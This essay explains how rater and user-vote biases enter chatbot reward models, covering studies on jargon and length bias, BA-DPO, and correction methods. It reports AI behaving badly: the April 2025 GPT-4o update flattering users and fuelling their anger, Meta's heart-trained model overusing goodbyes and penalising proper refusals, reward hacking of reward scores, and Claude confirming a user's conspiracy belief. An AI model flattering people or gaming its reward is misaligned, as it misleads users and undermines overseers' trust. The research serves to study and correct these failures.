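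Bharadwaj and colleagues also used three commercial chatbots as judges. The chatbots chose the agreeable answer 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than the people did.

### How a reward model can be more biased than its raters

A reward model can learn to reward jargon that raters only tolerated. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54% of the time. But when little else differed, people chose the answer with jargon only 21% of the time. In everyday comparisons, technical terms often come with expert detail, and a rater may choose an answer for its detail despite the terms. The reward model's training data shows only which answer won. Because technical terms are easier to detect than real expertise, the model can learn to reward the terms instead.

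A reward model also turns a slight preference among raters into a consistent one. Suppose 60% of raters prefer lists when two answers are otherwise equal. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score the list 0.4 higher in log-odds. Because its scores are fixed, it would rank the list first in every such pair, while a majority of three raters would choose the list only 65% of the time. Part of the gap between models and people may come from counting only which answer scores higher, however small the difference. This can't explain the gap on length, where models and people leaned in opposite directions.

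The skew in the training data doesn't explain the preference on length either. In the Skywork sample, length and vagueness were each linked to raters' choices about as strongly as in the controlled pairs. The reward models may have inherited these preferences from the language models they were built on, as they did with "love" and "freedom", or picked them up from parts of the dataset outside the sample.

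The comparison is also limited because the crowdworkers who judged the controlled pairs were not the people whose choices had trained the reward models. Wang and colleagues point out that Skywork combines data labelled by humans with data labelled by models, so some of those choices were not made by people. The study shows that these reward models differ from a group of American and British crowdworkers, but not exactly how far they differ from their own raters.

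To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the models further on the edited pairs. With 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, the models disagreed with the human majority on 33% of pairs on average, down from 39%, and their scores on a standard test of reward models barely changed.

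Most of the improvement was in jargon and vagueness. The improvement for length was too small to distinguish from chance. For lists and agreement, the reward models' conflict with people's preferences rose slightly, because the models had not favoured these features more than people did. The method teaches a model to penalise whatever feature the developer names, so the developer has to measure what people prefer before using it.

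### A hypothesis about strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged stress come to favour answers that immediately comfort and validate the user and put off practical advice. None of the tests above looked for this bias, and nobody has shown that it occurs. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, rather than from people who compare chatbot answers.

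Even a small effect could matter. Suppose strain affects a fifth of all comparisons and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more comforting of two equally good answers. Raters would then pick the comforting answer 53% of the time overall instead of 50%, and the reward model would score it 0.12 higher. With the β of 0.02 that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the formula for a fully optimized model multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 400, though real training stops short of full optimization.

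Companies with rating records could test this hypothesis directly by checking whether raters' preference for comforting answers grows with the time they have spent on distressing material. Stable preferences, after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines, would be evidence against it.

Outsiders can examine only finished models, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing them with 200 requests, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. If the hypothesis is right, answers about distress should offer unusually strong and early comfort, but answers to neutral questions should not. A model trained simply to be pleasant should be warmer in all its answers. Even a positive result would not show that strain was the cause, because a company might have designed its model to comfort people in distress.

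### When disagreement is not an error

Raters can disagree without either being mistaken, although the discussion above treats their choices as attempts to measure something, which they can get wrong. If someone asks a chatbot whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, for example, one rater may prefer an answer that stresses the parent's independence and another may prefer one that stresses family duty.

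The usual statistics can't distinguish this from carelessness. OpenAI's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is the rate we would expect if each rater independently chose the more popular answer 84% of the time. That could equally happen because all raters want the same thing and slip about one time in six, or because about one rater in six consistently wants something else.

Developers often treat such disagreement as a fault in the data. Nvidia collected three to five ratings for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. If those were still too far apart, it deleted the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Discarding ratings makes sense when one rater has overlooked a factual error, but in the care home case it would remove the evidence that people differ. The high agreement Nvidia reports among its raters also comes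 partly from discarding disagreements.

Keeping raters' disagreement in the data doesn't help if training then ignores it. If 70% of raters prefer the answer about independence, strong optimization can make the model give that answer almost every time, so that the view of the other 30% rarely appears. The same can happen with flattery.

Ouyang and colleagues recognise that matching the average rater's preferences may be the wrong goal. They suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, or building models that different groups can adapt to their own values. Davani and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, found that on subjective tasks, models that keep each rater's perspective separate can outperform models trained on the majority's judgement.

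Developers could also show raters the same pair again some weeks later. A careless choice will often change, while a choice that reflects a person's values or prejudices should usually stay the same. A rater who always marks down stories whose heroes have foreign names is consistent, and giving that rater a separate voice would preserve the bias. Someone has to decide which lasting differences a model should reflect, and at present the company that writes the guidelines usually does.

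## Estimating and removing rater bias: an experiment with planted prejudices

A company that pays raters usually has no answer key to check them against. Doctors who compile patient records have the same problem, since any finding may be wrong and nobody can look up the true one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers, using the pattern of agreement between observers.

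### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each label thousands of comments as insulting or harmless, and about half are insulting. Anna and Ben agree on 74% of the comments, Anna and Carla on 58%, and Ben and Carla on 56%. Carla agrees least with the others, so she is probably the least accurate.

Two more assumptions turn this hunch into figures. Each rater is equally likely to err on insulting and on harmless comments, and one rater's mistakes make another's no more likely. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

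2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first rater's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second rater's accuracy − 1)

The three pairs give three equations for three unknown accuracies. The solution is 90% for Anna, 80% for Ben and 60% for Carla.

These figures show how much weight each vote deserves. If Anna calls a comment insulting and the other two call it harmless, a majority vote labels it harmless. But Anna's vote favours "insulting" by 9 to 1, while Ben's favours "harmless" by 4 to 1 and Carla's by only 1.5 to 1. Combining these odds gives a 60% chance that the comment is insulting.

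Real votes never fit the equations exactly, and raters may make more mistakes on one kind of comment than on the other. Dawid and Skene therefore use the votes and the current estimates of the raters' error rates to calculate how likely each label is. They then re-estimate the error rates from those probabilities, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would fit the same agreement figures, because raters who are usually wrong also agree with one another. Ruling this out requires assuming that the raters are generally better than chance, which cannot be confirmed from the votes.

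### When raters err together

The assumption of independent mistakes fails if raters share a prejudice. Suppose Anna is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Carla have the same prejudice about which people write insults. They always give the same label, and it is right only 70% of the time. Anna now agrees with each of them on 66% of comments, and they agree with each other on all of them. The same equations give an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Carla and only 66% for Anna, who is actually the best rater. Labelling more comments won't correct these estimates.

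*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much accuracy a panel of AI raters loses when their errors aren't independent. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another in 1,000 cases. A hundred people had labelled each case, and their majority served as the answer key. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

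The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine models the result is 2.2, and adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 2.6. Dawid and Skene's method and another that weights votes by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Kohli could measure the loss only because there was an answer key, and a mistake shared by most of the hundred people would have counted as the truth.

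Shared errors also create false confidence. If a checker is right 70% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds that a label is correct by 2.3. Ten independent approvals would turn even odds into about 4,800 to 1. But if all ten checkers favor long answers, the later approvals may add no information. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a method which treats such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

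The paper's method tracks two possible explanations for an approval. Either the label is right, or it is wrong and a shared bias supports it. The method can then stop collecting approvals and pay for a new label or an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by 4.65% on average, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and someone has to specify beforehand which biases to expect and how strongly each affects the checkers.

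### A number for each rater's bias

Ferrara and colleagues also ask the developer to name the bias. Their method, bias-adjusted direct preference optimization or BA-DPO, applies to any feature that a program can detect in an answer, such as its length. It gives each rater a number, θ (theta), for how much that rater favours answers with the feature, and adds it to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = r(A) − r(B) + θ × (d(A) − d(B))

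Here r is the quality of an answer, and d is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. When both answers have the feature, or neither does, the last term is zero and the vote counts as usual. When only one has it, θ can account for part of the vote.

Training estimates the raters' biases while adjusting the language model, but only r affects what the model writes. Training therefore changes the model less than usual when raters prefer the answer with the feature they favour, and more than usual when they prefer the answer without it.

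### Sixty simulated raters

The researchers planted a known amount of bias so they could measure how much of it the method removes. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from a public dataset and signed many of the answers with invented names. The 89 first names came from published studies of discrimination, and each suggested the person's gender and whether they were black or white. In some pairs, the answers differed only in the first name.

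Sixty simulated raters then voted, four on each pair. Each vote depended on GPT-4's quality scores for the answers and on the rater's planted biases, which favoured women's names and black names by an average of about 1.0 in log-odds each. The direction was arbitrary, since the experiment studied how a preference spreads through training, not how prejudiced people are. All three groups of twenty raters favoured women's names on average, but one group leaned slightly against black names.

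The table shows the probability that a model signed with each kind of name. The small model has 0.5 billion parameters and the large one has 8 billion. The last row for each model uses the simplest version of BA-DPO, in which all raters share one bias number per feature.

| Model | Training | Woman's name | Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Before the votes | 50% | 52% |
| Small | Ordinary | 96% | 99% |
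| Small | BA-DPO | 55% | 61% |
| Large | Before the votes | 47% | 52% |
| Large | Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Large | BA-DPO | 49% | 56% |

Across both models and both versions of the method, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that ordinary training caused. With the signatures removed, a separate reward model scored the answers about as highly as before. An existing method that gives more weight to groups of raters whom the model fits badly removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. That method addresses disagreement between groups, but here the groups agreed about women's names.

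The version with a separate number for each rater recovered the planted biases with correlations of 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. Recovering them made almost no difference to the trained model, because the model gets no information about who will rate an answer and so can learn only what the raters have in common.

The group that leaned the other way made the correction harder. On pairs that differed only in whether the name was black or white, the votes favoured black names by 0.70 in log-odds, although the raters' average bias was 1.13. The vote figure is lower because even an extremely biased rater can't choose the favoured name more than 100% of the time. The single number for race settled below 0.70, and the rest of the bias stayed in the model.

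The experiment favoured the method because the simulated raters voted by exactly the formula it assumes and the researchers declared both biases. When they declared only the gender bias in one run, the probability of a black name stayed at 99%. The correction for gender also weakened, removing 28% of the gender shift instead of about 90%.

### Real raters and long answers

MultiPref is one of the few public datasets that record which rater cast each vote. Excluding ties, it has 30,847 votes by 227 people. Ferrara and colleagues specified length as the bias and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the answer it was paired with. Long answers won 73% of the votes on such pairs, or about 1.0 in log-odds.

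Ordinary training on these votes lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in both the small and large models.

Nobody planted this bias, so nobody knows how much there is to remove. As a check, the researchers tested how well the trained models predicted votes left out of training. After ordinary training, the small model did 13 percentage points better when the answers differed in length than when they didn't, a sign that it had learned the raters' preference for length. With BA-DPO, this gap fell to 2 points or less. An older method that penalizes length removed more of the increase, between 77% and 89%, but left the models preferring shorter answers. At the strength its inventors recommend, it cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens and made formatting such as lists and headings more common.

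Some of the raters' preference for length may also not have been bias. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study disliked extra words that added nothing. If MultiPref's raters are like them, many chose long answers for the information in them, and BA-DPO would remove some good judgment along with the bias. The method did attribute part of the long answers' success to quality, since it estimated a bias of about 0.8 for the small model, below the 1.0 in the raw votes.

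### What the votes leave open

More votes would not settle how much of the preference is bias. Suppose that when two answers differ only in length, most raters pick the longer one 73% of the time. In the formula, the value of length and the rater's bias must then add up to 1.0. Length could be worth 1.0 and these raters unbiased, or length could be worth nothing and each of them could have a bias of 1.0.

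Now add a rater who picks the longer answer 82% of the time, which is 1.5 in log-odds.

| | Length is worth 1.0 | Length is worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of most raters | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bias of the extra rater | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference between them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted votes for the longer answer | 73% and 82% | 73% and 82% |

Both explanations predict the same votes. The same is true if you add any other amount to the value of length and subtract it from every rater's bias, because the amount cancels in every comparison. Pairs of equal length don't help, because neither the value of length nor the raters' bias affects those votes. These shifts leave the differences between raters unchanged, so the differences are identifiable, meaning that enough votes would determine them, but the raters' average bias is not.

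Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes determine everything about the raters' biases except their average, provided that shared comparisons link all the raters. But the trained model depends heavily on that average. With the β of 0.1 they used, moving 1.0 from bias to quality multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 22,000 in a fully optimized model.

BA-DPO's result depends on where training starts, with all the bias numbers at zero and the model unchanged. In practice, training then mostly adjusts the bias numbers to account for the raters' shared preference, so the model stays close to its earlier rate. This was the right result for the names because the researchers had balanced them beforehand, but a model that came out of pretraining with a preference for men's names would keep that preference.

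A developer can instead choose a target rate. In a further experiment, the researchers set a target of 50% for both women's names and black names in the small model that ordinary training had biased. They trained it on its own answers with the signatures swapped, using a fixed correction in the formula and no new votes. The probability of a woman's name fell from 96% to about 50%, and that of a black name from 99% to about 47%. They describe the choice between keeping the original rate and setting a target as normative.

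### Goals and errors in behaviour generally

BA-DPO has to estimate only one number per feature because it assumes a great deal about how raters err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred about a person's wants without any such assumptions. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the more or less rational way the person turns wants into actions. Even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation would still have to separate the two.

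Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A man who eats cake every afternoon may want to eat it and be perfectly good at getting what he wants, want to avoid it and be perfectly bad at doing so, or want nothing and eat it regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not help to choose between explanations that fit equally well. These three explanations are about as simple as any can be, since each needs only a description of the behaviour and one short rule. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that is nearly as simple, with the wants and the planning both reversed. Raters who are right 90% of the time and raters who are wrong 90% of the time were just as hard to tell apart.

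Their poker example shows that the opposite explanation need not be absurd. Alice has a very strong hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She might want money and, judging by the odds, expect to win. But she might also want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because she takes his confidence to mean that he has the tens.

One objection is that we could watch Alice play other hands, including some in which she knows Bob's cards. The authors agree that this would work in practice, but point out that people who judge each other this way already assume a great deal. For example, they have to assume that Alice wants the same thing in every hand.

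They can't prove one part of their case, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones, because nobody has written the sensible explanation down. They argue instead that it must contain a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language used, and they have to exclude unreasonable languages.

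Despite this result, people may still be able to know what others want. They constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would let a machine work out the rest.

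### The cost of a wrong assumption

If assumptions are unavoidable, it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) find that, in the worst case, a program whose model of people omits even a tiny bias in their behaviour can infer goals that are wrong by any amount. Under conditions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the model of people, so a more accurate model would reliably lead to better inferences.

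*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from people's irrationality with the harm from misunderstanding it. In simulated decision problems and a driving task, programs with a correct model of the irrational behaviour inferred goals fairly well, and some kinds of irrationality made goals easier to infer. Programs that assumed random errors, as the Bradley-Terry model does, did much worse.

One example is a person in a grid who plans at most four steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward without considering another one farther away. A program that assumes the person's errors are random infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one, or better.

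### Supplying the missing number

Evidence from outside the votes can determine the average bias, which BA-DPO leaves open. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgments from raters known to be unbiased, though they haven't tried it. Suppose a trusted panel votes on 400 pairs that differ only in length. If it picks the longer answer about half the time, length is worth nothing and the other raters are biased. If it picks the longer answer 73% of the time, length is worth 1.0. Chance would typically move the result by only 2 or 3 points, so 400 votes would be enough to distinguish the two cases. Choosing the panel is harder. OpenAI picked its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreeing with its own researchers, and a panel picked that way would make the researchers' biases the standard.

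A company could also vary the rating conditions at random. If it hid the signatures from half the raters, any systematic difference between the two halves' votes would come from the names. To test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's idea that strain changes a rater's judgments, it could randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral material before they make the same comparisons. Such experiments show what a condition changes, but someone still has to decide which condition produces better judgments. The company also can't hide an answer's length from the person reading it.

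For some answers, the company can measure what happens afterwards. It could randomly give students long or short explanations and see who solves the next problem. For programming answers, it can run the code. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on such tests is biased, the bias comes from the tests. But few moral questions have an outcome that would settle them, and when one seems to, people may disagree about whether that outcome matters most.

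The remaining option is to declare a norm openly. Most people would accept without any data that the same answer is worth as much signed "Emily Miller" as "Greg Miller", and anyone with access to the model can check whether it follows this rule. There is no equally obvious rule for how much an answer's length should count. Ferrara and colleagues recommend involving the people affected in deciding which features count as bias. Value learning was supposed to make it unnecessary to write values down, but one rule about signatures is far easier to write than a full account of what makes an answer good.

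### Differences that a reward model cannot see

Unlike an ordinary reward model, BA-DPO uses information about which feature divides the raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what an ordinary reward model learns when votes depend on something missing from its data, such as a rater's income or mood, or the instructions the rater received. The paper calls this missing information hidden context.

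In the paper's main example, an AI adviser helps students apply to American colleges, and users vote on its answers. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are wealthy and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Including the information benefits users by an average of 3.2 points, but it loses the vote by four to one, so the reward model learns to score answers that include it lower than answers that leave it out.

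The paper proves that, given unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another answer, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how much is at stake for them. The paper also proves that no method restricted to such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. It doesn't treat average benefit as a perfect standard, since it can give too much power to a few people with extreme preferences.

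As a remedy, the researchers train reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half the votes rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones, with no labels to show which were which. The test used jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25% of cases. The best of the new models, judging each answer by the bottom of its range, did so in 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness. Judging by the average of the range instead raised the figure to 32%. A wide range indicates that raters disagree, so the method can't detect a bias they all share.

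People can disagree because they choose carelessly, because their values differ, or because a form makes them choose when they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three situations that would each split an anonymous vote evenly.

| Situation | Raters who change their answer when asked again | Raters who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | None |
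| Two equal camps with firm views | None | None |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | All |

Each situation calls for a different response. A developer could average out the wavering, adapt the model to the two camps, or ask users what they want when there is no general preference. The authors prove that anonymous votes cannot distinguish the three situations, but that combining repeated questions with an option to abstain can. So far they have tested this only on simulated data. Neither addition would expose a bias that the raters share.

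All these methods assume that raters vote for what they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. For example, someone who wants one answer to win can rank its closest rival last. Paid raters usually have little to gain from this, but users of a released chatbot may care a lot about how it answers.

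## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user votes

Once a chatbot is on the market, its users can rate its answers too. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and some let people react with an emoji. These votes cost the developer nothing and come from the people the product is for. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid raters follow guidelines the developer wrote, so their choices may not reflect what ordinary users care about.

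User votes also lack some of the safeguards of paid rating. Nobody screens the voters, tells them what to look for or pays them to check facts. They rate answers to their own requests, where the wish to be agreed with may be strongest, and most users never vote. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such votes. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

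### The release and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its GPT-4o updates on several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Other changes included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought the votes had probably amplified the shift toward flattery, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It didn't specify in its account how much each change contributed.

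Changes that look safe separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than an honest one, while the vote signal scores it 1.0 higher. If a model starts with 50% flattering answers, the table shows its share after full optimization with a β of 0.1.

| Version | Flattering answer's lead in reward | Share of flattering answers |
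|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.5 | 0.7% |
| Another change cuts the primary signal's penalty to 0.3 | −0.3 | 5% |
| Votes get 30% of the weight | −0.05 | 38% |
| Both changes | +0.09 | 71% |

With either change alone, honest answers remain in the majority. With both, flattering ones take over.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of people using the old one. Those users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the test results, and it released the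 update because users had responded well.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not only flattering users but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

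OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which OpenAI also used in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained to win their votes will do well in such a test because it flatters them.

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Others at the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The warning sounds clearer in this account than in OpenAI's own.

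The problem probably began before the update. According to the same investigation, reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So the rollback restored a version that was less flattering than the April one but may still have had the same fault.

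### What Meta's model learned from hearts

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show the effect of votes alone. Han and colleagues at Meta ran a more controlled test on the company's Meta AI chatbot. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to a vote signal.

The researchers used the "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message, as their training signal. They chose it partly because users who gave hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The researchers took a million messages, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. They combined this prediction with two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, trained on data from paid annotators.

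Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. According to the paper's summary, helpfulness and safety were maintained, but the helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, and the safety score also fell.

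The model learned to say goodbye because users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye after every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

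The extra goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in the rate of hearts. If they had all remained twice as likely as usual to receive a heart, the rate would have risen by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The reward model also learned what people don't give hearts to. It sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a harmful request, and removing such cases from the data barely helped. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Part of the reason may be that its training treated every message without a heart as a negative example. People rarely send a heart for a correct answer to a tax question, so training would have done almost nothing to reinforce recognising one.

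### Why Meta stopped short of using votes as a reward

A second Meta team was more sceptical. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs-up votes and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. It judged these predictors unsuitable as a direct reward, because each vote depends on much besides the answer being rated.

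One problem with training on user votes is when people cast them. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, then give it to the concrete answer that follows. A predictor trained on these votes scores a long answer above a clarifying question, even when what the user wants is still unclear. Users also vote at the end of conversations, when both sides are trading thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learns to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues link this to OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT.

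The balance of positive and negative votes also differs greatly between activities, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts votes can therefore do well by recognising the activity without assessing the answer. It can also attribute a user's satisfaction with earlier messages to the latest one.

Most users share these habits, so more votes would not correct the predictor. Someone who gives a thumbs-up after "good night" may not want a chatbot that says good night more often.

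Meta's team now uses votes in a more limited way. For each user message, a model writes several candidate answers, reward models score them, and the best becomes a training example. Predicted thumbs-up votes and replies count as additional scores, but the main reward comes from trained annotators' comparisons of answers. The vote predictor can therefore influence which of a few answers the model copies, but the model cannot keep searching for new ways to raise the predicted vote.

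The team had already learned from its twelfth version to be careful with the main reward. Reward scores favoured that version's answers over the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. When real users tried it, activity among those who used the characters fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to raise its reward scores instead of pleasing people.

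Meta still aims for engagement when it uses annotators. They rank answers by how engaging they are, and the company judges each version by how much people use it. Using annotators protects the model from misleading votes, but a character that engages people by flattering them could still do well.

### Who casts the votes

Even if every vote were a considered judgment of one answer, counting votes would give more weight to people who vote more often. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users cast 60% of the votes. They choose agreeable answers over blunter ones 70% of the time, while everyone else does so 40% of the time.

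| How the developer counts | Calculation | Agreeable answers win |
|---|---|---|
| Each vote once | 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 40% | 58% |
| Each person once | 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 40% | 41.5% |

Most people in this example prefer the blunter answer, but a reward model trained on the votes learns to favor the agreeable one. Optimization then widens the gap. With a β of 0.1, a model that began by giving agreeable answers 50% of the time would, when fully optimized, give them 96% of the time if it learned from votes and 3% of the time if its training counted each person once.

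The accounts from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic discussed here do not report how many votes the most active users cast, or whether a paying customer's vote counts for more than a free user's. Subscribers could have more influence even if all votes count equally, because people who use a chatbot more have more answers to vote on. A large business customer can also complain directly to the developer, and that complaint does not appear in the voting data.

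Meta's two papers illustrate the choice between counting votes and counting people. In the experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues divided the number of hearts by the number of prompts, so someone who sent 200 prompts counted 200 times as much as someone who sent one. For one of their main measures, Nie and colleagues averaged each user's activity and then averaged across users, which gives every user equal weight. They also capped each character, however popular, at 3% of the training conversations. A developer could cap each user's votes in a similar way.

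Giving every voter equal weight would still leave out the people who never vote. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Cisco researchers Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite figures from an earlier publication on their method. Users of commercial chatbots voted on between 0.5% and 5% of answers, and were 10 to 30 times as likely to vote on some topics as on others. The researchers assume that dissatisfied users vote more often than satisfied ones.

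When so few users vote, most votes can be negative even if most conversations went well. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 conversations go well. If 1% of the satisfied users vote and 5% of the dissatisfied ones do, the developer receives 80 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. Approval appears to be 44%, although 80% of the conversations went well. The developer would receive the same votes if only 44% had gone well and everyone were equally likely to vote. As with the average bias of paid raters, collecting more votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

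Morandi and Viswanathan's correction therefore needs outside information. It starts from the rough assumptions that around 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. It sorts conversations by topic and estimates the quality of the answers for each topic. The researchers tested it on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer, so they knew that 62.5% of the answers were good. They simulated the users' votes.

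The raw votes gave a quality estimate of 26%. The corrected estimate was 55%, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 72%. Across tests that varied how much more often dissatisfied users voted, the corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 percentage points. Versions of the method without the outside assumptions were off by 22 to 33 points in the main test. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to vote, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw votes.

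It is uncertain how well this method would work on a real product. Morandi and Viswanathan believe companies can get the necessary figures from their own dashboards, but a dashboard can't show how many satisfied people didn't vote. The simulated voters also never misjudged an answer, whereas real users may upvote an answer because it flatters them. The method would count those votes as evidence of a good answer, because it can correct only for who votes. It estimates a product's overall quality, and the researchers have not used it to train a model.

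### Approval from people a chatbot may have misled

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025 to find out what users reward. They used a model to look for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, was leaving moral judgments to Claude, or was letting Claude make or carry out personal decisions. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a plot against them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote every message the user sent to a romantic interest.

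Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it did not arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

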